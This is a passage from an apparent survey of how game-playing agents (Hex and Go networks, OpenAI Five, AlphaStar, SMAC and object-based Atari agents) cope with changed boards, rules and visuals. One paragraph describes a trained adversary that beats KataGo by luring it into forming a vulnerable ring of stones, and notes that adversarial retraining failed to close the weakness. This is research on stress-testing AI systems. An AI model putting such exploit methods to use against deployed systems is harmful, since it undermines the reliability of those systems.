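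There were four such problems for each size, or 72 in all. The graph network got one wrong, Gao's design got 31 wrong, and the U-Net got 36 wrong. On boards of 14x14 and larger, Gao's design failed 22 of 48 problems. An agent that ignored the distant cell and always blocked would have failed 24, since blocking was correct in half of them. Both convolutional networks also made errors on 11x11, the size they had trained on, so an unfamiliar size was not the only cause.

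Yet Gao's design beat the graph network in actual games on most sizes from 8x8 to 15x15 when neither used search, losing its advantage only on the larger boards. Keller and colleagues conclude that local patterns matter more in Hex than they had expected, and that convolution is better at detecting them. The U-Net accepted every size but played well only on 11x11. Gao's design became much weaker when the researchers removed from its input a border of coloured stones that marked each player's sides.

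The researchers also trained all three designs on a small set of 8,000 recorded games to predict the winner. The graph network was the most accurate on new games because it overfitted less than the convolutional networks, which overfitted heavily. Late in a game, many stones no longer affect the result, and a network that takes the full board as input can memorize them. In the graph representation, a 7x7 position and a very different-looking 11x11 position can reduce to the same graph.

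Transformers also connect distant points directly. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated transformer and convolutional blocks in an AlphaZero-style network. On 19x19 Go, this raised its accuracy at recognizing ladders from 59 to 80 percent. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide it. These networks trained and played on the same board size, so the result doesn't measure transfer. It does suggest that the weakness with long-range patterns is already present on familiar boards and that a larger board makes it more harmful.

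### From 9x9 to 13x13 in Hex

Gao and colleagues used supervised learning to train their network to predict the moves and results in recorded games by MoHex 2.0, a Hex program that uses tree search. They then put the network into MoHex's own search and played the new program against the original. Both programs ran 10,000 simulated lines of play per move. They played two games from each possible opening move, with each program going first once, which made 162 games on 9x9 and 338 on 13x13. The table gives the new program's win rates in percent after 100 passes through the training data.

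| Board | Trained on 9x9 | Trained on 9x9, move predictions only | Trained on 13x13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 72.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| 10x10 | 77.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| 11x11 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| 12x12 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 75.7 |
| 13x13 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

The 9x9 network was still useful on 13x13, but its lead was slight. It won 54.1 percent of 338 games, a score that a program of equal strength could easily reach by luck. Gao and colleagues also tested nine earlier versions of the network, and eight of them lost more than half their games on 13x13.

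The middle column shows that the network's value predictions were weaker than its move suggestions. In that test, the program used the network only to suggest moves, and judged positions as MoHex 2.0 does, by quickly playing them out with stored patterns. This lowered its win rate on 9x9 but raised it on 13x13 by more than nine points. A good move in Hex often depends on the arrangement of nearby stones, which looks the same on a board of any size. The value of a position depends on whether a chain can cross the board, which takes more steps on a larger one. A search can also recover from a poor suggestion by looking at other moves, but a wrong value directly distorts how it compares them.

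The test somewhat exaggerates the difference, because MoHex's developers had tuned its quick playouts mostly on 13x13 games. This gave the playouts an advantage on the board size where the network's values were worst.

Transfer to smaller boards was much easier. The network trained on 13x13 won at least two-thirds of its games on every size, and it predicted moves more accurately on 9x9 than on 13x13. Small boards are simpler, and they are also a special case of large ones. If stones of the right colours fill the outer rows of a 13x13 board, the remaining cells form a smaller Hex board. Similar situations can arise in 13x13 games, but no 9x9 game includes a connection across 13 rows.

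The 9x9 network was also a good starting point for further training. After 10 passes through the 13x13 data, it won 72.4 percent of games on that board. A new network needed more than 40 passes to exceed 70 percent.

MoHex 2.0 was a modest standard. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that computers did not surpass people at Hex on large boards until 2020. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the specialist program KataHex won every 13x13 game against several general-purpose programs. Gao's results therefore show how much skill carried over between board sizes, but that skill was below the best human level.

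### When the smaller board is the better place to train

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) seem to find the opposite in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained a separate AlphaZero-style network on each of several Hex board sizes for 20 hours. They then tested each network on the other sizes, without further training, against the network trained on that size. The table gives win rates in percent over 300 games.

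| Trained on | Tested on 9x9 | Tested on 13x13 | Tested on 19x19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7x7 | 38.3 | 76.7 | 91.7 |
| 9x9 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 13x13 | 0.7 | – | 100 |
| 19x19 | 0 | 0 | – |

Networks moved from small boards to large ones won nearly every game, and those moved the other way lost nearly every game. The choice of opponent mostly explains this. Games on a large board last longer and each move takes more computation, so a network completes much less training in 20 hours. The 19x19 network was evidently still weak at 19x19. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, used the same established program as the opponent on every board size.

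Both results can be true because a 9x9 network loses some of its skill on a larger board but may still beat a network that has spent the same time learning on that board from scratch. Training on a small board first can therefore make sense when computing time is limited. The advantage depends on the game, however. In Gomoku, where the goal is five stones in a row, the 9x9 network won only 18.7 percent of games on a 19x19 board.

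Changing the goal hurt performance far more. In misère Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses. Every network trained on ordinary Hex won 0 percent of its misère games, and the misère network won 0 percent at ordinary Hex. This is expected, since the networks had no input describing the winning condition. The search applied the correct rules, but presumably it seldom reached the end of a game and so relied on values learned for the opposite goal.

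Soemers and colleagues also moved networks between different games by matching inputs with similar meanings, such as the positions of each player's pieces. Most of these networks won almost no games without further training. However, a network trained on Minishogi, a 5x5 form of Japanese chess, won 97 percent of its games at full 9x9 shogi, though its opponent had again trained for only 20 hours on the larger game. Another 20 hours of training on the new game often helped, but networks that started with Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count, often remained worse at ordinary Hex than networks that had never played Diagonal Hex.

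Rigaux and Kashima found similarly mixed results in chess. They represented each possible move as an edge between two squares, which let one graph network play on both 5x5 and 8x8 boards. After training only on 5x5 boards, the network had an Elo rating of 807 on the 8x8 board, compared with 667 for a small AlphaZero-style network trained on 8x8. The ratings compare only the programs in the study, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In one sample game, the network trained on 5x5 boards seemed to undervalue its knight, which has little room to move on a board that small.

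Fine-tuning on the full board raised the rating to 1,876. A smaller graph network trained on the full board from the start reached about the same level in similar time, so training first on the 5x5 board did not clearly save computation. Rigaux and Kashima trained each network only once.

### KataGo beyond 19x19

KataGo's developer trained a single network on many board sizes from the outset. In the 2020 version, half the games in most of the main training run were on 19x19 boards, and the rest were on boards from 9x9 to 18x18, with larger sizes more common. Later networks trained on boards from 7x7 to 19x19. In a forum thread, *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, the developer reports that these networks played acceptably on larger boards, up to 29x29, without training on them. At widths of 40 to 60, their output became "really crazy".

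The user Friday9i, who trained a network for large boards, gives a more detailed account in the thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*. By this account, the standard network is strong up to 25x25 and occasionally makes errors, such as passing too early, up to 30x30. Errors are frequent between 30x30 and 40x40, and on larger boards the network needs almost constant human supervision. *Extra Networks* likewise describes the official networks' play as nonsensical on boards with sides in the 30s.

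The score estimates may be part of the reason. In Wu's formula, the multiplier on the squared term stays between −0.10 and 0.15 on all the training sizes, but it is 2.15 on a 29x29 board and 4.31 on 35x35. Later layers then receive numbers far outside the range they were trained on. No experiment has isolated this cause, but it is consistent with Friday9i's observation that the standard network plays surprisingly well on 7x50 boards. These boards are very long but have only 350 points, slightly fewer than the 361 on a normal board, so distance alone does not explain the failures on large square boards.

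Friday9i fixed much of the problem by continuing to train a KataGo network for more than a year on three graphics cards. About 15 percent of the training data came from new games on large boards, eventually up to 50x50, and the rest came from KataGo's regular games. The new network then played the standard network on 29x29, with each searching 1,000 positions per move. It won 395 games, drew one and lost nine, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Its lead was about 200 points on 25x25 and 25 points on the usual 19x19 board. Above 37x37 it still made some scoring errors, and on the largest boards it sometimes left neutral points unfilled at the end.

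The regular games in the mixture probably helped preserve the old skill. Another KataGo network was fine-tuned for several months on 9x9 positions alone and became one of the strongest available for that size. *Extra Networks* warns users not to expect it to be any good on other boards, because it will no longer evaluate them accurately. The page gives no match results, so it is unclear how much skill the network lost on those boards. It still accepts all the old sizes, but fine-tuning changed weights it relied on to play on them.

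A network trained on a narrower range of board sizes can still play usefully on a somewhat larger board. One early test network trained on many rectangular boards up to 15x15, but never on 19x19. *Extra Networks* rates its 19x19 play as weak for a program but possibly very strong compared with human amateurs.

### Different rules and unfamiliar positions

KataGo handles some rule changes by including the rules in the network's input. Go has several versions of the rule against repeating a position, and some rule sets let players capture their own stones. White also receives extra points, called komi (usually 7.5 in KataGo's matches), to make up for Black moving first. In training, KataGo chose the rules at random for each game and usually drew komi from a bell curve centred on 7, with a standard deviation of 1. In one game in twenty the standard deviation was 10, which exposed the network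 to some extreme values.

The network can therefore learn that the same position is winning with one komi and losing with another. The misère Hex networks had no such information. Wu expected this variety to have little effect on KataGo's playing strength and included it mainly to help people analyse their own games. The method covers only rules that the designers listed in advance, so another developer had to train a special network for "kill-all" Go, in which Black starts with a large group of stones and tries to stop White from surviving anywhere.

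KataGo trained on varied board sizes and rules but was still vulnerable to unfamiliar positions on an ordinary board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program that learned to exploit KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. The adversary used less than 14 percent of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. Human experts can win the same way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that such attacks also beat a professional-level program built on a transformer, so convolution is not the only cause. They also trained KataGo through nine rounds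 of attack and defence, but a new adversary still won 81 percent of games against the resulting program, using less than 5 percent of that program's training computation. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

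## StarCraft II and Dota 2: the settings in which agents beat professionals

KataGo's developer could list rule variations in advance because the rules of Go fit on a page. The video game Dota 2 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code for its rules, and its publisher, Valve, was changing them about every two weeks when OpenAI (2018) began testing its agent, OpenAI Five, against people. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II. Rules or maps changed during both projects, and the developers either trained the agents further or avoided what was new.

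### OpenAI Five's version of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, normally chosen from a pool of 117. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which five copies of one network each control a hero. About seven times a second, each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and picks an action. The network trained with PPO, playing 80 percent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019).

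OpenAI started with a small part of the game and added to it. In June 2018 both teams used the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Rock Paper Shotgun's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots sets their sights on the big leagues* lists the other exclusions: wards (items that reveal part of the map), Roshan (a powerful monster that belongs to neither team), invisibility, scans, summoned units and illusions.

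For a match in August, OpenAI lifted the bans on wards, Roshan and invisibility and added 13 heroes: Axe, Death Prophet, Earthshaker, Gyrocopter, Lion, Queen of Pain, Razor, Riki, Shadow Fiend, Slark, Sven, Tidehunter and Witch Doctor. AFK Gaming (2018) reported that six items were still banned: Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge and Infused Raindrop. OpenAI allowed Bottle in October and Divine Rapier in November.

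| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five | Heroes | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same five on both sides | Several per team |
| 5 August 2018 | Team with four current or former professionals | 2–1 | Pool of 18 | Several per team |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted | Several per team |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two teams of top professionals | 0–2 | Chosen by a third party | One per team |
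| October 2018 to February 2019 | Three professional teams | 10–0 | Drafted, preset or mirrored | One per team |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | Pool of 17, drafted | One per team |

The championship match still had restrictions. OpenAI had dropped the hero Lich after a patch changed its abilities, and it left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, not the network, controlled purchases, ability upgrades, the choice of items to carry and the movements of the courier, a unit that delivers purchases to the heroes.

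These rules also affected the human players. OpenAI Five had trained for the restricted game. OG's players knew its 17 heroes, but professional teams normally draft from more than 100, and OpenAI had acknowledged in 2018 that a small pool makes the game very different at the professional level.

The small pool of heroes also made the draft easier. The network could estimate its chance of winning from the first moments of a game, so OpenAI calculated this chance for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams and used a program to search for the best picks. With 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion pairs, and Irpan (2019) pointed out that this method would then fail and the agent would have to learn to draft. The choice of heroes could decide a game. The audience picked OpenAI Five's heroes for the game it lost on 5 August, and OpenAI (2018) reported that the network estimated its chance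 of winning at 2.9 percent before play began.

Until mid-August 2018, each hero in OpenAI Five's matches had its own courier, which opponents could not kill. The constant deliveries of healing items let OpenAI Five keep attacking when its heroes would normally have had to retreat. The rule then changed to the usual single, vulnerable courier, and OpenAI Five trained with it for six days before losing two games at The International, a major Dota 2 tournament. OpenAI doubted in *The International 2018* (2018) that the courier was to blame. The Wire thought in *DotA Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* that the agent was not ready for the change.

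The match record gives OpenAI some support, because Team Secret had already won two of three games under the old courier rule. But the opponents at The International were also stronger than those on 5 August, and a third party chose the heroes, so two games are not enough to tell how much the new rule mattered.

### Surgery: keeping a network through changes

Starting again after every patch would have been too expensive, since training took months. Yet a network's shape depends on what it observes and what it can do, so a new input leaves it with missing weights, much as a larger board does for some Go networks. Berner and colleagues developed a set of methods they call surgery, which build a larger network that initially plays like the old one. If π is the old policy and π̂ the new one, the aim in the simplest case is

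π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Suppose, in an invented example, that one unit in the network calculates 2 × health, and that the developers want to add a timer as an input. They give the timer a weight of zero:

2 × health + 0 × timer

The timer's weight starts at zero, so the result is the same as before, whatever the timer shows. If the timer is useful, further training moves its weight away from zero. A random starting weight would send noise through the rest of the network and could destroy skills it had already learned.

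New units inside the network start with random incoming weights, so that they differ from each other, and with outgoing weights of zero, so that they initially have no effect on later layers. This method does not work for the network's memory, because the memory's output feeds back into itself. When the team doubled the memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they instead used random weights small enough not to cause a noticeable drop in skill.

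When a new version of Dota 2 changed the game, no choice of weights could offset the change. But Berner and colleagues found that they could usually switch the training games to the new version and continue, because the old policy played well enough to adapt. Where possible, they phased in new features by raising the share of training games that included them from none to all, and they slowed down if the agent got worse.

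They had learned this from Buyback, an action that revives a dead hero in exchange for gold. When the network first controlled Buyback in place of a script, it used the action badly. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games full of such mistakes, and its overall skill fell.

OpenAI carried out more than twenty surgeries in ten months. The last patch arrived eight days before the match with OG, so the project achieved its practical aim. But the policy was fine-tuned on each new version, so these results don't show how well it played that version beforehand. The April 2019 agent won 99.9 percent of games against the August 2018 agent on the newer patch. OpenAI notes that using this patch favours the later agent, which had trained on it. The later agent had also trained with eight times as much computation, so the win rate does not isolate the effect of the patch.

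Surgery may also have limited the agent's skill. After the championship, Berner and colleagues trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. In two months, with about a fifth of the computation, it reached a win rate of over 98 percent against OpenAI Five. Earlier training on Diagonal Hex seemed to limit some ordinary Hex networks in a similar way. However, Rerun also benefited from better training settings found during the first project, so OpenAI Five's earlier training is only one possible reason for its lower skill.

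### Random variation and larger hero pools

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but got confused against people. The team then randomly varied the health, speed and starting level of units during training, and the agent began to win. Later, a test player who had consistently beaten the one-against-one version started to lose after the team increased the variation. These observations fit the results from Procgen and Amidar, where more varied training also helped, but they did not come from controlled experiments.

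The final agent trained with random line-ups from its pool of heroes, random changes to the items they bought and the strength they started with, and different amounts of health for Roshan. The team also assigned heroes to random lanes, the main paths between the bases, and penalized them for leaving, but this had little benefit in a controlled test.

Expanding the hero pool from 5 to 18 had barely slowed training, so after The International OpenAI tried pools of up to 25. After several weeks of training, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with these heroes. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that new heroes needed more time to catch up with old ones.

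Berner and colleagues also compared hero pools of different sizes early in training. An agent trained with 80 heroes reached a given level of skill at about 0.8 times the speed of one trained with 17. They infer that a much larger pool might need only about 20 percent more training, but admit that the slowdown could grow later. The attempt with 25 heroes suggests that the slowdown might grow in this way.

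Neither experiment tested an unfamiliar hero. In the comparison of pool sizes, all test games used the five heroes from the smallest pool, and every agent had trained with them. In a held-out test, an agent would train on, say, 70 heroes and then play ten others. This would be especially hard for OpenAI Five, because its network receives the names of units and abilities as categories and would have learned nothing about a name it had never encountered.

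Playing with human teammates was a zero-shot test for OpenAI Five, because copies of the network had controlled all five heroes on its team in training. At the April event, people took over some of those roles. The agent already knew the heroes and rules. OpenAI was surprised by how well the mixed teams worked, and testers reported feeling supported by the agent, but these reports are weak evidence of how much its play suffered from the change.

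### Four days against the public

A best-of-three match gives people little chance to find a weakness and use it again. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with heroes meant to exploit OpenAI Five's perceived weaknesses, but lost. OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019. Its learning was switched off, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a trick that worked once could work again.

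OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent, against 3,193 teams. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, often because they were losing. Without those games, its win rate is 99.0 percent. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams.

One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots ten times in a row. Even a team with a 50 percent chance of winning each game would do that only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a repeatable method. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the streak to split-pushing, in which players attack different parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight.

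This may have worked because OpenAI Five relied heavily on group fights. The Wire observed that OpenAI Five's heroes stayed together during the August 2018 losses even when they didn't need to. Berner and colleagues had noticed a similar habit in training and introduced the random lane assignments to discourage it.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, said no one had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that work against hand-programmed bots. Split-pushing does not contradict this, since few teams won more than once. But the public had only four days to look for exploits, and no one would have found KataGo's weakness so reliably without a program trained to look for it.

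### AlphaStar

StarCraft II usually has two players. Each gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players can see only the areas near their own units. They choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

DeepMind tested two separate systems under the name AlphaStar. The first beat the professionals TLO and MaNa in matches that Packt Hub dates to January 2019. OpenAI notes that AlphaStar beat professionals in private but lost its live match. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this first version preliminary. The second system reached Grandmaster, the top league. DeepMind started its training over from networks that had learned by imitating people, so the January results are not evidence about the second system.

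*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the later system, which has a separate main agent for each of the three races. Each agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to beat 84 percent of ranked players on average. The agents then trained for 44 days in a "league" of almost 900 saved opponents.

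The league was meant to prevent a problem with self-play. An agent may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat older ones, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Half of a main agent's games were therefore against past players in the league, with more games against those it found difficult. If the agent beats an opponent in a share w of games, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to

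(1 − w)ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 100, 80 and 40 percent of the time would have weights of 0, 0.04 and 0.36. The agent would never play the first, and would play the third nine times as often as the second.

The league also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In a simplified experiment with one map and one pair of races, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. OpenAI Five's training had no exploiters, only older versions of itself.

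Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against a set of opponents that had learned specific human strategies and that the main agents never played in training. The main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as training went on, which is good evidence of generalization to new opponents. The evidence covers a limited range of new strategies, because the main agents had also learned from human games and sometimes received rewards for following strategies taken from those games.

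The agents played their final test under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They saw the map through a movable camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, limits that a professional player had approved. After 30 games with each race, their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and higher than those of 99.8 percent of ranked players.

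AlphaStar was tested on only four of the seven maps in use at the time, although DeepMind says that it played "without any game restrictions" and on the same maps as people. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test. Instead of retraining the agents, Vinyals and colleagues had them play only the four maps kept from the old set. This was within the rules, because Battle.net also lets people choose four maps. But the three new maps would have been an ideal held-out test, with new layouts and the same units and rules, much like unseen levels in CoinRun.

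The matches also did not test how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI Five's public test was tougher in that respect, although its version of the game was narrower. The table summarizes the conditions for both systems.

| | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | AlphaStar, ladder matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Pool of 17 heroes; no items for controlling several units; scripts for purchases and couriers | One race per network; four familiar maps; camera view and action limit |
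| Varied in training | Line-ups, items, starting strength, Roshan's health, older opponents | Opponents' races and strategies, exploiters, human strategies to follow |
| Tested with no further training | Human opponents and teammates | Human opponents and held-out agents |
| Not covered by these tests | The other 100 heroes; the excluded items | The three new maps; repeated play against the same people |

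The restrictions on Dota 2 made the research manageable, and OpenAI removed many of them within a year while keeping the same basic learning algorithm, PPO. In June 2018, the absence of wards, Roshan, invisibility and normal couriers had seemed serious. OpenAI later added them, which is good evidence that PPO could learn a fuller version of the game, given enough computation. It is much weaker evidence that the trained policy could handle changed rules, because OpenAI Five trained with each new feature before its main matches.

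The same distinction applies to AlphaStar, whose training method worked for three very different races but produced a separate network for each. The published evaluations of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show strong play against unfamiliar human opponents, but include no comparable test with unfamiliar heroes, units or rules.

### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

Human opponents vary their play, so neither system could have won by repeating a memorized sequence of actions. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular research benchmark based on StarCraft II, did not rule out winning this way. It has 14 small battles against the game's built-in opponent, and a separate agent controls each friendly unit. A given battle always starts with the same types of units in the same places.

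Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only the current time step and a label for the unit they controlled. Because these agents could not see the enemy, their allies or their own health, they could learn only which actions to take at each time step, as the Brute did in Atari games.

In several battles, blind agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, did as well as agents that could see. In others they did worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues tried a second method, QMIX, in the battles that the blind MAPPO agents had not completely solved. At least one of the two methods produced a good blind policy in all but four battles. In one of those four, six units must block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

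A second experiment helps explain this. Ellis and colleagues took trained QMIX agents that could observe the battle and tried to predict the agents' estimates of future reward using only the time step. For most of an episode, the typical error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate. The battles evidently went much the same way each time, so observing them added little information.

In their replacement, SMACv2, a program draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle. Units also have more realistic ranges of sight and attack. Blind agents failed to learn a good policy in any of the new battles. Agents that could see also did worse in them than in the old ones, and very rarely won when 20 units faced 23.

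SMACv2 fixes the problem of memorized sequences, but it draws unit types with the same probabilities in training and testing. It therefore tests whether agents can handle new combinations of familiar units, just as Procgen tests them on new levels from a familiar generator.

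## Agents built on objects, relations and world models

Most of the agents that failed on altered games had learned to map pixels directly to actions, and many researchers blame this design. When the paddle in Breakout is moved up a few pixels, the ball still bounces off it and a broken brick still earns a point. An agent trained only to pick good actions doesn't have to represent facts like these, but one that did should cope with any change that leaves them true.

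Designers have therefore tried to build in what usually stays constant: objects, the relations between them, and how the game responds to actions. If an agent receives a list of objects, changes in colour should not affect it. A relation such as "this key fits that lock" should carry over to new arrangements. A world model should let the agent work out new moves when its old ones stop working. In each design, people supply some of the structure that an ordinary agent would have to learn, and the more they supply, the less the results show about what the agent can learn for itself.

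### Schema Networks

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns the rules of Breakout and plans with them. Its input is a list of entities, which in these experiments were the individual pixels of the ball, paddle, bricks and walls. Every entity has the same set of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is at a certain position or belongs to a certain part of a brick.

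From play, the agent learns small cause-and-effect rules called schemas. A schema lists conditions on an entity and its close neighbours, and sometimes an action. If all the conditions hold, it predicts an attribute or a reward at the next step. In an invented example, one schema might be "a ball pixel is next to a brick pixel, so a reward follows". Several causes can have the same effect, so the rules combine as

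schema = condition₁ AND condition₂ AND …

effect = schema₁ OR schema₂ OR …

An entity stays where it is unless a schema predicts that it will move. Schemas refer to entity types and relative positions, so a rule learned from one brick applies to every brick on the screen.

The learning program adds one schema at a time. Each new schema must make no false predictions on the data so far and should explain as many unexplained events as possible. The program then removes any unnecessary conditions from the schema. This method works only if the same situation always has the same result, as it does in this version of Breakout.

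To choose its actions, the agent first runs the schemas forward to find which rewards might be reachable. It then works backwards from the earliest one, looking for a schema that would produce the reward, then for schemas that would produce that schema's conditions, until it reaches actions it can take now. The forward step can overestimate what is possible. For example, it may find that the paddle can reach either of two places but miss that the paddle cannot be in both at once. The backward search therefore checks that the plan is consistent, and if it finds no consistent plan, the agent tries the next reward. The agent also looks for ways to avoid predicted penalties.

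Kansky and colleagues trained the agent on a small version of Breakout for 100,000 frames and tested it zero-shot on altered versions. One had the paddle a few pixels higher, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen. A third had a group of bricks that reappeared in a random place after each hit. The last, called juggling, had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air. For comparison, they trained A3C agents on standard Breakout, some with only the image and some with added channels that labelled the objects.

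| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.33 on standard Breakout, so the higher paddle and the wall lowered its score by almost nothing. In juggling, it scored very close to zero, the best possible score. Object labels raised A3C's average in two of the four versions and made no useful difference in the other two. A3C's scores varied widely in the two versions where the average rose. Most of the Schema Network's advantage therefore seems to come from its rules and planning.

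A further test checked whether the agents had learned what caused rewards. In training, six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one, and all were placed at random. In the test, the bricks that lost points were all on one side. The Schema Network aimed for the other side and averaged 5.77 points, compared with 1.55 for A3C with object labels and −3.80 for A3C without them.

The A3C agents in the main comparison were probably weak. They trained for 200,000 frames, while Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent trained for 43 million. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so the table doesn't show how much the changes lowered its score. The performance of Gamrian and Goldberg's well-trained agent still collapsed when the picture changed, which suggests that the weakness is real even if this comparison exaggerates it.

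People supplied all of the agent's perception. The agent received every pixel with the correct one of 53 labels: 21 for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, and one each for walls and the ball. It therefore never had to find a ball in an image. The experiment assumed a working vision system, and that system would have had to deal with a stray rectangle in the background.

Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of Schema Networks that predicts only what changes from one frame to the next. After training with one ball, it scored about as well with two. It too received the type of object at each pixel. In some games it broke many bricks and then stopped making progress because the next reward was too far ahead for its planner to find. Although the agent learned explicit rules, some of them treated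 an action that had merely coincided with an event as a cause, and the planner had to work around them.

### Attention between parts of the screen

The agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) is given much less information and starts from pixels. An ordinary convolutional network turns the screen into a grid of cells, each tagged with its coordinates. The agent treats each cell as an entity, whether or not it contains an object, and relates the cells through attention, the operation used in transformers.

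For each cell i, the network calculates three lists of numbers, qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ. It compares qᵢ with the k of every cell to decide how relevant each one is, and collects their v in proportion:

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

new information for cell i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, suppose the cell with a red key scores 3 with the red lock's cell and 0 with three other cells. The red lock's cell then receives 87 percent of the weight. The calculation is the same for every pair of cells, however far apart they are, while a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring cells. Repeating the calculation lets the network follow a chain of relations.

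The main test was Box-World, a puzzle in a room of 12 by 12 pixels. The player picks up a coloured key, opens the box with a lock of the same colour, finds another key inside, and continues until it reaches a gem. Each key works once, and opening a box that does not lead to the gem ends the level. In training levels, the player had to open one to four boxes to reach the gem. The agent with attention solved more than 98 percent of these levels, while a similar agent with extra convolutional layers solved fewer than 75 percent.

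On levels that needed 6, 8 or 10 boxes, the agent with attention still solved more than 88 percent without further training. The other agent solved 5 percent of the levels with six boxes and none with eight or ten. In another test, the solution required combinations of key and lock that had appeared only on false trails in training. The agent with attention solved 97 percent of these levels and the other agent solved 13 percent. Training had penalized opening those boxes, so the weaker agent may have learned the shortcut of avoiding particular colour combinations.

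These are large differences, but Box-World suits this design unusually well. A key is a single pixel, so dividing the screen into cells comes close to dividing it into objects. The results in StarCraft II were less clear. The agent with attention scored higher than the agent without it in five of seven small training scenarios, tied in one and scored lower in one, mostly by narrow margins. Zambaldi and colleagues then took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two soldiers and gave them five. The best run with attention did better than the best run without it, but results varied a lot between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

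### Object lists on the simplified Atari games

The decision trees that exposed the Pong shortcut come from agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot first gets a list of objects with properties such as type, position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues found that SCoBots scored at least as well as image-based PPO agents on nine Atari games, and slightly higher on five of them.

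The agents Blüml and colleagues tested on easier versions of Atari games included SCoBots and several others that work with objects, all trained with PPO. Colour changes hardly affected these object-based agents. But turning the player's boxer red in Boxing lowered the image-based PPO agent's typical score from 99 to −1, and turning the paddle and ball red in Breakout lowered it from 391 to 4.

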